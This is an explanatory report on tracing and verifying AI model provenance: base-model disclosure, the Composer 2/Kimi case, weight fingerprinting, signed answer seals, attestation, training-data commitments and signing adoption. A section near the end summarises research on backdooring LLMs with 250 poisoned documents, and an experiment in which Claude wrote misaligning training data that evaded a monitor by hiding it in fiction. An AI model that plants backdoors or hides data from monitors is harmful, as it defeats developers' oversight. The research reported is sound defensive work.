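Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined the descriptions of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face on 8 August 2025. Of these, 568,496, or 29.6 per cent, named a base model. Some of the rest were trained from scratch and had no base model to name, but for most models on the site, nobody can trace the ancestry from the description alone. Makers fill in the base-model field themselves and do not sign it.

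Such information also tends to disappear when somebody builds a product on a model. Jewitt and colleagues looked at applications that used models with a full licence text and a copyright notice. The application kept the model's notice in only 121 of 2,104 cases.

Signed lineage records would make these declarations harder to alter. In Sharif's proposal, each record contains a hash of the previous one, and the chain runs from the training data through the weights and any quantised version to the server and its answers. A user could check the chain from any record back to the training data. The draft names fine-tuning as a stage in a model's life but defines no record for it, and the record for weights has no field for a parent model. A developer who fine-tuned another company's model could therefore complete the chain without naming that model.

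Adding the field would be easy, but a developer could still leave it empty, and no signature can reveal a parent that nobody declared.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Anysphere launched Composer 2, a coding model for its programming tool Cursor, on 19 March 2026. The announcement presented it as Cursor's own model and did not mention an outside base model. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a user called Fynn intercepted the tool's network traffic and found the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and RL stands for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward.

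Cursor confirmed the connection within hours and closed the gap that had let Fynn see the name. Cursor had blocked such interception for its previous model, so the discovery depended on an oversight. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that, by Cursor's account, about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

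In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor had access to Kimi K2.5 through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other companies. To make Composer 2, Cursor continued the base model's pretraining and then applied reinforcement learning, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the successor, Composer 2.5, also starts from Kimi K2.5.

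The ancestry still mattered to two committees of the US House of Representatives, which began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that Composer 2 was a specific target. The committees published their findings in November. By then SpaceX owned Cursor, and Anysphere had told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, as Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*.

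Signatures would not have revealed any of this. Moonshot's signature would have stopped matching the weights after the first step of further training. Cursor could have signed Composer 2 with its own key, and that signature would have been valid whether or not the announcement mentioned Kimi.

### Reading ancestry from the weights

If a developer does not declare a parent, the weights may still reveal it. Cisco cites Composer 2 as one reason for its Model Provenance Kit, a free tool that estimates whether two models have a common origin. It first compares their configurations. If these leave the matter open, it loads the weights and compares:

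- the geometric relationships between the lists of numbers, called embeddings, that represent words and parts of words
- the sizes of those embeddings
- the small normalisation layers, which change little during fine-tuning
- the way the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last
- the values of the weights themselves, in a sample of matching layers.

The tool combines the results into a score between 0 and 1 and treats 0.70 or more as a sign of common origin. Cisco leaves the vocabulary out of the score because unrelated models often share one. Users can compare two models directly or search a database of about 150 base models.

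Cisco tested the tool on 111 pairs of models, 55 of them related, and it was wrong on four. It recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantised copy, including models that another organisation had released under a new name. It also distinguished models that shared a design but were trained separately. The four errors involved drastic changes, such as cutting a model from 12 layers to 4 or rebuilding its vocabulary.

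These results are good for honest relabelling and ordinary modification. Cisco's listed test cases do not include a model whose maker altered the weights to hide the parent, as someone evading a licence or ban might. A high score also does not show which of two models came first.

The tool needs weights that anyone can download, so it could not have tested Composer 2, which Cursor offers only as a service. An outside auditor could fingerprint Composer 2, or any other model that stays on a company's servers, only if the company gave it access to the weights.

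### Distillation

A developer can also copy a model's abilities without its files through distillation, which means training a new model on the original's answers. The new model can have a different design and start from random weights, so its files may contain nothing that a hash or fingerprint could connect to the original.

Sharif reports that three AI laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges to extract a leading model's capabilities. Concern about unauthorised distillation was also part of the background to the House inquiry, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

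Sharif lists distillation among the threats that signed records address, but the records address only part of it. If somebody serves a distilled copy under the original's name, the missing or wrong signature can expose it. But a laboratory that publishes the copy under its own name can sign every record truthfully, apart from a vague description of the training data.

*Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (Das, 2026), another draft, would limit how much of a model's output anyone could collect through a controlled channel, however many requests they sent. This could make copying slower and more expensive, but it would not help a user find out whether a finished model is a copy.

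### Which model answered the request

Many people use models that a provider runs for them over the Internet. The provider tells users which model it is running, but they cannot check this directly. A provider could save money by serving a smaller model or a more heavily quantised version. A router, which passes requests on to several providers, could send a request to a cheaper model and charge for the one the customer chose. Sharif and Flores both describe this substitution as a real problem, but neither gives figures on how often it happens.

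Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, proposes to make answers traceable. The individual draft dates from 7 August 2026 and borrows from email, where the sender's domain signs messages, lists the servers allowed to send them and publishes a rule for unsigned ones. Its equivalents are a signed seal on each answer, a register of providers with their authorised endpoints (the web addresses that serve their models), and a declared sealing policy. The procedure is roughly as follows:

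1. The user's software looks up a record under the provider's Internet domain. It points to the provider's entry in the register and contains a hash of the provider's public keys.
2. The software fetches the register and checks its signature with the registrar's key, which it already has. The register expires, normally after an hour.
3. The software sends the request with a new random number.
4. The provider returns the answer with a seal, which is a signature over the provider's name, the model's name, the time, the random number, a hash of the request and the exact bytes of the answer.
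5. The software checks the seal with a key from the provider's entry. It also checks that the entry lists this model and that the seal is recent and contains the right random number.

The random number stops anyone from passing off an old answer as a new one. The hash of the request shows whether anyone changed the question in transit. If the answer arrives word by word, the provider sends one seal before the text and another after it.

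Under the policy "all", the provider commits to sealing every answer, so the software treats an unsealed answer in the provider's name as a failure. An attacker therefore cannot avoid the check by removing the seal, as they can with a downloaded model by deleting model.sig. Like a ROA, the policy is distributed separately from the item it covers, so removing the seal does not remove the policy. Under "none", the software accepts an unsealed answer and reports it as unsealed.

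Suppose a customer asks a router for model X, whose provider seals all its answers, and the router uses the cheaper model Y. If the router removes the seal, the customer's software reports a failure. The router cannot forge X's seal without the provider's private key, and if it passes on the genuine seal for Y, the customer can see Y's name. Under the draft, the software therefore accepts sealed answers that arrive through an unlisted address and reports them as relayed. Requiring a listed address would prevent an honest router from showing which model it had used.

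The register is another party to trust. Someone who stole the registrar's key could not invent keys for a provider that publishes the hash of its keys under its own domain, but could still mark an honest provider as revoked. Flores does not specify who would run a register or how a provider would qualify for an entry, so it is still an open question who may serve a model under a given name.

### What a seal proves

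Flores states that a valid seal proves only that someone with a registered key claimed the named model produced this answer at about this time. A provider that runs model Y but signs "X" still produces a valid seal. The customer has a signed false claim that the provider cannot easily disown, but needs other evidence to show it is false. A provider could also report its key as stolen, which would invalidate all earlier seals made with it, and an outsider could not tell whether the theft was real.

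The name on the seal may also cover several models, such as a full-precision model and its 4-bit version, in which case the seal shows only that one of them answered. Flores advises providers to use a separate name for each fixed set of weights. The two sample formats for word-by-word answers cover only the text meant for the user. They omit tool calls, the instructions a model uses to operate other software, although changing those could do more harm than changing the text.

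No register was operating in August 2026, and Flores knew of no provider that signed its answers. The draft comes with working software for checking seals and a mock provider to test it. Competing formats include the Crovia seal, also submitted to the IETF. *AFiR SPICE Profile* (2026), a draft for chains of cooperating AI agents, reports that its signed receipts and model records were in production use by June, so Flores may have been unaware of some signing. These efforts do not form a common system that a customer could rely on.

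### Hardware attestation

Stronger evidence would come from the machine that ran the model. Some processors can isolate a program in a trusted execution environment, which is meant to prevent even the machine's operator from inspecting or changing the program. The hardware in effect hashes the software it loads and signs the result with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. If that software hashes the weights before using them and keeps its signing key inside the environment, its signature on an answer is evidence about which weights produced that answer.

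In Sharif's draft, the provider publishes a record that ties a signing key to the hash of the weights on a server and includes the hardware's signed report. Every answer then carries the hash and a signature made with that key. Customers could compare the hash with that of the published files if the model is open-weight. If the weights are secret, customers could at least see whether the hash had changed since the previous day.

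Another individual draft at the IETF defines a receipt for a single answer that links the model, the input and the output to the hardware's report. Anyone relying on the receipt still has to check the report. The current version supports only Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and Intel's TDX, which isolate software running on a server's main processor. A provider would need further evidence about the GPUs that run the model, such as the NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode in Sharif's example.

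To lie about which model it runs, a provider would have to break the hardware's protection or exploit a flaw in the measured software, which is much harder than signing a false model name. The customer has to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the provider, and somebody has to examine the measured software, because the hardware would accurately report a program that hashed the weights and then ignored them.

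Attestation shows which weights ran, but not where they came from. If a provider runs a 4-bit copy, the copy's hash will not match those of the developer's signed files. To link the copy to those files, the customer would need the quantiser's manifest and confirmation from someone who had rebuilt the copy.

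## Signed statements about training data

A hash identifies a model's weights exactly, but nobody can tell from it which documents the model was trained on. The developer has to supply that information separately and can sign it. How much the signature proves depends on what the developer signed and whether anyone could observe the training.

### One hash for a whole training set

A developer can commit to millions of documents without publishing any of them by building a Merkle tree, the structure Sentry uses for weights. Suppose the training set contains four documents, A, B, C and D, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256.

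1. The developer hashes each document: a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D).
2. It hashes the results in pairs: p = H(a, b) and q = H(c, d).
3. It hashes those two results together, which gives the root: r = H(p, q).
4. It signs r and publishes it.

Changing one letter in any document would change r. Suppose a newspaper owns C and wants to know whether the set contains it. The developer sends the newspaper d and p. The newspaper hashes its article to get c, computes H(c, d) to get q, then computes H(p, q) and compares the result with r. A match proves that C is in the set, and the newspaper has not seen A, B or D. The proof stays short as the set grows. Sharif's sample record covers 15 million documents, and a proof for a set that size needs at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

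The newspaper needs the exact bytes the developer hashed. Developers usually strip menus and formatting from web pages before training, so the newspaper's own copy would probably give a different hash.

Suppose the developer also trained on a fifth document, E, and left it out of the tree. The signature is still valid, and the other four documents still have working proofs against the root. Even if the developer published all four hashes, the owner of E could show only that E is not on the list, which the developer already claimed. A ROA is stronger because it makes routes from every unlisted network invalid, and other networks can see those routes. By contrast, outsiders cannot see which documents enter a training run.

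### Formats for data records

In Sharif's draft, the signed training record contains the Merkle root of the training documents and the number of documents. It also states whether all the documents are licensed and gives the result of a screening for poisoned documents, which are planted to change the model's behaviour. An auditor with the documents can recompute the root, but would have to repeat the licence review and the screening to check the other two fields. A hash links this record to the one for the weights, so the developer can't quietly substitute another data set later. However, a dishonest developer could have linked the weights to any data set in the first place. The draft dates from March 2026 and was due to expire on 2 October.

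*Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), best known for signed labels on images and video, treats a data set as an "ingredient" of the model, recorded with its address and hash. For a data set with many files, it suggests a plain list of hashes, which is simpler than a hash tree but much longer to distribute. The training, test and evaluation data can each have their own list, because an attacker can also harm a model by moving data between them. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning data, so the format has a field for the parent model, which Sharif's lacks.

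*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a fuller record that also covers the training code, software versions, settings and random seeds. The developer signs the record through Sigstore and ties it to the hash of the finished model, so nobody can attach it to a different model. This gives an auditor more to check, but every entry is still the developer's own account.

### Existence, use and completeness

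A signed statement about training data can contain three different claims:

- The data set existed by a certain date.
- The developer trained this model on it.
- The developer used nothing else.

Only the claim that the documents existed by a certain date is easy to prove. A developer could backdate its own signature, so Sharif recommends having an outside service time-stamp the root hash. The time stamp proves that the documents existed before it was issued.

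The other two claims require evidence about the training run. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed that developers hash their training data so that others could later verify the training. The method guarantees only that the developer used the stated data. That is not enough for the third claim, according to *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data. A developer could train a model on privately collected data first and on the trust's data afterwards. Every step on the trust's data would be genuine, so the checker also has to know the starting weights.

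### Checking parts of a training run

Repeating a whole training run is too expensive to do routinely. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) pointed out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government doing so would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers it audited combined. Their cheaper method, proof of training data, requires the developer to hand over the data, the code and the checkpoints saved during training. The checker re-runs a few stretches between checkpoints and applies two further tests.

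The first test uses the order of the data. The developer computes a random seed from the hashes of all the documents and a small number of its own choice:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), number)

The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training documents. Changing a single character in one document completely changes that order, so a false data set would not fit the checkpoints.

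The second test uses the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just seen. For a document d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues measure

M(d, W) = average loss on text held out of training − loss on d

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. M normally peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. If a sample of documents shows no such peak, the developer probably invented the checkpoint.

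Undeclared data is harder to catch, because the checker cannot test for a document it does not know about. In experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, adding 50 per cent more text of the same kind to one stretch of training changed the weights noticeably more than usual, and so did adding 5 per cent of a different kind. The checker could then re-run that stretch. But Choi and colleagues acknowledged that modest additions to a few stretches would go undetected, and that these could be enough to insert a backdoor. Their method also does not cover reinforcement learning, which was part of Composer 2's training, because the data does not exist before training begins.

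Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, check individual updates, the small changes that training makes to the weights after each batch of data. For every update, their software records a hash of the batch and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after. The fingerprint after one update must match the fingerprint before the next, starting from weights that the checker knows. The software also repeats a random 1 per cent of updates with the declared data and compares the results. If an attacker uses undeclared data in k updates, this catches at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^k, which is 63 per cent for 100 updates and 95 per cent for 300.

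In Liu and Sharma's tests, the software almost always detected added, removed or replaced data once the amount was large enough to poison a model. Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly over the run, which makes them easier for a random check to catch. They also tried to alter a finished model without changing its fingerprint, and the check caught every attempt.

This method comes closest to proving the third claim with a practical amount of computation, but the checks run on the developer's own machine. The fast version relies on an obfuscated program that Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot copy or imitate, but a determined developer controls the machine and has plenty of time to try. The largest run used only two GPUs.

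### Zero-knowledge proofs and attested hardware

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a program on the developer's machine. The developer writes the training computation as a set of equations and proves that it knows values that satisfy them all, without revealing the data or the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that existing systems can do this for fine-tuning that trains a small added component and leaves the base model unchanged. Proving one step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, so proving a run of 1,000 steps would take roughly 34 to 69 hours. The proof covers only the fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what data the base model was trained on.

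Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove the results of a finished large language model because they consider it impractical to prove every step of its training. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model scores on them. For a model of 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The proof reveals little about the training data, although an unusually good score on a particular text is a common sign that the model has memorised it.

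In *ZKPROV* (2025), an authority other than the developer, such as a hospital, approves a data set. The company running the model attaches a proof to each answer, connecting the answer to the approved data. The authority's role resembles that of an address registry, but the authority can vouch only for data it owns.

Attested hardware can show which weights a server runs, and it could also cover training. A program inside the protected environment would hash the data, train the model, and sign the hashes of the data and the trained weights. If the program started from random weights and accepted no other data, its signature would support all three claims.

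Protected environments on ordinary processors are too slow for training. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) therefore keeps only the model's state and the checking program in the protected environment, sends the heavy computation to an unprotected GPU, and recomputes random parts of it to check the results. Newer NVIDIA systems extend the protection to the GPUs. They also encrypt the links between the chips, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes.

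*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that manufacturers have accepted weaker protection against physical attacks to keep such systems fast. This is a serious gap when the developer is under suspicion, because the developer may own the building where the chips are. Training on rented machines would provide better evidence, as long as the cloud company does not help the developer cheat.

| Method | Extra cost | What the checker relies on |
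|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, 2023 | 1.3% of the training computation, plus any re-runs | access to the developer's data and weights, and similar hardware |
| Liu and Sharma, 2026 | up to 19% more time and 11% more memory, for 2 billion weights | a program the developer cannot copy or alter |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning | about 1,000 times the duration of each step | cryptography |
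| Attested GPUs | under 7% when running a model of 8 billion weights; training may differ | the manufacturer, and the physical security of the machine |

### Accurate records of harmful data

Even a complete and truthful record does not make the data safe. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on data that included documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and behaved normally otherwise, while 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

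Before this result, researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which would have made larger models harder to poison. The experiments used a simple backdoor and models far smaller than today's largest, so 250 documents may not be enough for every attack. But Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

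A developer who unknowingly collected those 250 documents from the web would include them in the Merkle tree, and every inclusion proof would be valid. The record becomes useful once somebody identifies a poisoned document, because other developers can then check whether their own training sets contain it. If an attacker instead added the documents without declaring them, and they affected 250 separate updates, Liu and Sharma's random 1 per cent check would have about a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one. Packing them into fewer updates would make them harder to catch but probably less effective, since Souly and colleagues found that a model needs more poisoned examples when each batch contains many of them.

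Screening the data does not solve the problem either. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed Anthropic's Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned without alerting a monitor, and let it practise against that monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The monitor resembled those that Anthropic uses in production alongside other defences. An attacker would not normally get to practise against a developer's private monitor, so this monitor faced a harder test than it would in most real cases. The result still shows that a developer could truthfully sign "documents flagged: 0" in Sharif's format for data that makes a model misaligned.

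### What developers disclose now

Most developers on Hugging Face do not make even an unsigned statement about their training data. Jewitt and colleagues found a named training data set for only 136,890 models, 7.1 per cent of those on the site. Among models with at least one "like" and their ancestors, they could match only 10,193 of 12,514 data-set names to a data set on the site.

Signing would not make the licence information much more reliable. Of 1,015 data sets with a common permissive licence label, only 36 included the licence text. A developer who signed a statement that all its data was licensed would often rely on such labels.

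The EU's AI Act is one of two laws that now require some disclosure. It obliges developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers of older ones have until 2 August 2027. In the European Commission's template, developers name the main public data sets and the most heavily used web domains, and describe licensed, user and synthetic data. For scraped text, most developers have to list the top 10 per cent of domains by volume, so a website that supplied only a few hundred documents would usually not appear.

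California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022 that Californians can use. Developers must post on their websites a general description of their training data sets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of items, when they collected the data, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued to stop the law, arguing that it exposes trade secrets, but in March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend it.

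Neither law requires a signature, a hash or any proof that the description is complete. The EU Act lets the Commission fine developers from August 2026, but its recitals say that officials should not check the training data work by work for copyright compliance. Publishing a time-stamped Merkle root with each summary would take developers little effort and reveal almost nothing about the data. A regulator or court that later obtained the documents could confirm that they were the ones the developer had committed to. It would still need other evidence to tell whether the developer had left any out.

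## How much partly adopted model signing would protect

A developer's signature protects a deployer only if the developer signs the model and the deployer checks the signature. The available broad counts for model hubs are a few years old and show almost no signing. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) examined 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face in August 2022. Only 132 (0.21 per cent) had any signed commits (a commit is one recorded change to a repository). Of 6,243 organisations, 199 had proved to Hugging Face that they controlled a web domain, and only two of those had a repository with a signed commit.

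*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared Hugging Face with three sites that distribute ordinary software. It covered packages with at least five versions, or at least five commits on Hugging Face. The table gives the results for 2023.

| Registry | What it distributes | Position on signing | Items signed | Signatures that verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
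| Maven Central | Java packages | required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | container images | optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python packages | discouraged from 2018, ended in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | AI models | optional | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, developers signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits, and 296 of those signatures verified, or about one for every 6,800 commits. Schorlemmer and colleagues could not find out why the others failed, because Hugging Face does not publish its users' keys and declined to share them. The figures for Maven Central and PyPI somewhat overstate failures, because the study counted a signature as failed if its key had since expired.

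Both studies predate the OMS format, and they counted signatures on individual changes. A repository can mix signed and unsigned changes, whereas an OMS signature covers all of a model's files. NVIDIA and IBM now sign models in this format, but nobody seems to have counted the OMS signatures across a whole hub or how many deployers check them.

Checking is probably rarer than signing. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, writes that companies still have to check by hand when they deploy a downloaded model.

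### Registry rules moved signing, and attacks did not

Schorlemmer and colleagues also studied what makes software maintainers sign. They could not assign maintainers to registries at random, so they ran a quasi-experiment, which uses existing differences. They listed rule changes, attacks, government actions and new standards, then compared daily signing rates before and after those that seemed to matter, allowing six months for an effect. A change at only one registry would suggest that its rules were the cause, while a change at several would suggest a shared cause.

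- In March 2018 PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and its signing rate fell.
- In September 2019 Docker Hub began to show more information about where images came from. Its signing rate rose in early 2020, while the rates at PyPI and Maven Central did not change significantly.
- In April 2019 attackers broke into Docker Hub, and more than 100,000 users had to secure their accounts. Signing did not increase significantly, even there.
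- In December 2020 news broke of the SolarWinds attack, one of the largest ever made through a software supplier. Neither the attack nor the US executive order and technical guidance that followed had a discernible effect on signing.

The 97 per cent figure is weaker evidence for compulsory signing than it appears. Maven Central required signatures throughout the period, so Schorlemmer and colleagues could not compare signing rates before and after the requirement. They had to assume that maintainers behave alike at all four registries and that nothing else about Maven Central explains its rate. They thought Hugging Face was the most likely exception, because many of its users are researchers with little incentive to follow secure engineering practices. It also had too few signatures to include in the before-and-after tests. Still, the result fits what happened in routing, where one national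 registry's campaign produced ROAs for most Chinese routes.

Better tools improved the quality of signatures but not their number. Docker Hub's tool prevents anyone from uploading a faulty signature, yet maintainers signed only 1 per cent of images. No registry in the study both required signatures and supplied such a tool, the combination that Schorlemmer and colleagues recommend.

Starting to sign also seems to be the hardest part. On Hugging Face, the chance that a commit was signed was 0.07 per cent overall but 15.1 per cent if an earlier commit in the same repository was signed. On Docker Hub, the equivalent figures were 2.5 and 88.3 per cent. Some of this gap must exist because people who choose to sign are already more likely to sign again, so getting a reluctant developer to sign once would probably have a smaller effect than these figures suggest. Sigstore designed its signing library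 so that training programs such as PyTorch could sign a model whenever a developer saves it, which would spare developers the first step.

### The share of downloads that signing protects

Suppose an attacker replaces the files of a genuine model on a hub and deletes the signature. A deployer is safe only if the developer normally signs the model, the deployer checks signatures, and the deployer refuses files that have none. Let

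- s be the share of downloads that are of models whose developers sign them
- v be the share of deployers who check signatures
- e be the share of those checkers who refuse unsigned files.

If the three are independent, the protected share of downloads is

P = s × v × e

Nobody seems to have measured v or e, so these numbers are illustrative. With s = 0.5, v = 0.4 and e = 0.25, P is 0.05. Half of all downloads are of signed models and two in five deployers check signatures, but the attack still works on 95 per cent of downloads. If a careless attacker leaves the old signature in place, everyone who checks is protected, and the protected share is s × v = 20 per cent.

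The three factors are unlikely to be independent. Strictly, v should be the share of people downloading signed models who check signatures, and e the share of those checkers who refuse unsigned files. A deployer who refuses every unsigned file can run only signed models. In the example, such deployers make up 0.4 × 0.25 = 10 per cent of the total, so the protected share is 10 per cent, not 5. The simple formula suits deployers who refuse an unsigned file only when they know that its developer signs.

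However, attackers can reduce this protection by choosing their targets. P describes a random download, but an attacker can pick a popular model whose developer does not sign, and signatures then protect nobody who downloads it.

Faulty signatures would probably lower e. A deployer who rejected every Maven Central package with a failed signature in 2023 would have rejected more than a quarter of the signed packages, nearly all of them presumably genuine, and would soon have relaxed the rule. Network operators had a similar reason for not dropping invalid routes in 2016.

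### Better and worse placed than routing

A deployer who checks a file and then runs that same file does not depend on anyone else's checks, so each deployer who starts to check files and refuse those that fail gains the full protection at once. A filtering network does depend on others, and in the routing simulations of 2017, filtering by tens of thousands of smaller networks achieved little without the largest providers. The disadvantage for models is that a deployer who checks nothing gains nothing from another deployer's checks, whereas a small network behind a filtering carrier is safer without doing anything.

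Missing records do more harm in model signing than in route origin validation, because an attacker can delete a model's signature but not a victim's ROA. The protection from one network's own check is therefore s × v. For models it is s × v × e, and in the example e removes three quarters of the protection.

Hosted models have a problem similar to hidden diversion in internet routing. If a hosting company loads a swapped file without checking it, its customers have no file to check, just as a network that filters out invalid routes cannot see what its provider does with its packets. A signature on each answer would only confirm which model the company believes or claims it is running.

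A similar gap affects quantised and fine-tuned models. Suppose a quantiser downloads a model that an attacker has swapped, converts it and signs the result. A careful deployer checks the quantiser's signature, finds it valid and runs the attacker's model. The quantiser's download and the deployer's download both have to be safe. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being protected, and the two are independent, both are protected in only 0.25 per cent of cases.

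### What each remedy would change

The table continues the illustrative example.

| Change | s | v | e | Protected downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 5% |
| hubs get every model signed | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 10% |
| all loading software checks, same share of checkers refuse | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| checkers refuse any unsigned file from a developer who signs | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 20% |
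| all loading software checks and refuses such files | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The row in which all software checks signatures probably overstates the protection. People who check only because their software does so by default have not decided to refuse anything. If all these new checkers accept unsigned files, e falls to 0.1 and the protected share stays at 5 per cent.

### Checks by the hub at upload

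A hub that checks models at upload is similar to a large provider that filters routes, because its checks cover users who have never heard of signing. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle signed each uploaded model through Sigstore under the developer's login. Kaggle then verified the signature and displayed the result, and users could repeat the check.

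Software developers have long used a similar system on the code-hosting site GitHub, which automatically signs most changes (commits) that people make through its website. *Analysis of Commit Signing on Github* (Shittu, Sadik and colleagues, 2026) covers 16.1 million commits by 71,694 developers. Of the commits made on the website, 96.4 per cent were signed, compared with 5.2 per cent of all others. Automatic signatures made up 83 per cent of all signatures. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) reports signatures on 17.6 per cent of 5.87 billion public commits. If GitHub is typical, websites rather than developers made most of those signatures.

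An automatic signature proves less than one made with the developer's own key. GitHub's signature confirms that somebody was logged in to the account, so a thief with a stolen login gets the same "Verified" badge as the owner. The Kaggle design has the same weakness. An intruder who controlled the hub could also get certificates in any user's name, although Sigstore's public log would record them.

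CoSAI recommends that hubs verify signatures between upload and download, and suggests that they reject models whose signatures are invalid. It sees limited value in this for deployers because they should check signatures themselves, but that underrates the benefit as long as most deployers do not check. An attacker could still upload a fake model with no signature, so a hub would also have to refuse unsigned updates from accounts that normally sign. This would stop a thief who has the developer's upload password but not the signing key, unless the upload login also creates the signature.

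### Loading software that refuses by default

KServe, a widely used program for running models on a company's servers, normally downloads the model whenever it starts a new copy and does not verify the files. Kliukovkin, who contributes to the project, has proposed a check at that point. The proposal was still under review in July 2026. It has two modes:

- In enforce mode, the model does not start if its signature is wrong or missing, or if the check cannot finish for any other reason.
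- In warn mode, the model starts anyway and the operator gets a warning. Kliukovkin intends this only as a temporary step for companies that are switching over, and writes that it provides no integrity guarantee.

A company could turn on enforcement for one team at a time, and individual teams could not weaken the setting themselves.

Enforce mode fails closed, the opposite of what Snijders advises network operators, but a failure does less harm than it would in routing. A company whose check fails cannot start new copies of a model but can keep using those already running. Kliukovkin accepts that an attacker who controls the storage could prevent models from starting. Kliukovkin also says that checking a login-based signature requires access to Sigstore's public services. A breakdown there could therefore affect many companies at once. Companies can avoid this dependence by using plain keys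 or storing each model's expected hash.

Cost is a weaker objection than it used to be. Spoczynski and Melara argued that checking very large models on ordinary processors at every stage was impractical. Kliukovkin measured the time to download 140 gigabytes, about the size of a 70-billion-weight model:

| Method | Time | Extra |
|---|---|---|
| download only | 2,220 seconds | |
| hash during the download | 2,220 seconds | under 0.1% |
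| hash after the download | 3,407 seconds | 53% |

Hashing during the download adds almost no time because the processor can hash data much faster than it arrives. The test machine received only about 63 megabytes a second, so the delay would become noticeable on much faster connections. Kliukovkin did not measure how long it takes to verify the signature, but that time does not depend on the size of the model. The check happens only once, so another program with access to the files could change them afterwards.

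A valid signature can also belong to the wrong model. An attacker who controls the storage could supply an older version with a known flaw, or a different model by the same developer, and its signature would verify. Kliukovkin's proposal therefore also compares the model's name and, where available, its version with what the company requested. How to ensure that a company gets the latest version is still an open question. RPKI repositories use dated, numbered manifests for this purpose.

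### "All my releases are signed"

Software that refused every unsigned model would reject most of the models people use today, so software that refuses unsigned models by default needs a way to tell which models should have a signature. CoSAI argues that nobody can pass off a model as a developer's work if that developer signs everything. This is true only for users who know that the developer signs everything, and the developer has to tell them through a channel that an attacker does not control.

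E-mail has such a channel in DMARC, which lets a domain's owner tell receivers what to do with messages that fail authentication. Flores modelled the "all" and "none" policies for hosted answers on it. No equivalent for weight files seems to exist, but it would not be hard to design. IBM, for example, could publish a record under ibm.com that lists its Hugging Face account, the identity that signs its models and the date from which every release has a signature. Software would then refuse any unsigned new Granite model in that account. An attacker on Hugging Face could delete the signature but not the record at ibm.com. For the developers the policy covered, the check would include refusal, as in the 20 per cent row of the table.

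Such a policy would have several weak points:

- The software has to know that the hub account belongs to the domain. Hugging Face's domain verification could supply the link, but only 3.2 per cent of organisations had used it in 2022. A lookalike account would fall outside the policy altogether.
- An attacker might block the lookup. Under Flores's rules, software must not treat a failed lookup as "none" and falls back on the policy in a separate signed register. A scheme for weights would need a similar rule.
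- A developer who forgets to sign one release makes a genuine model look false, much as a mistaken ROA makes an honest route invalid.

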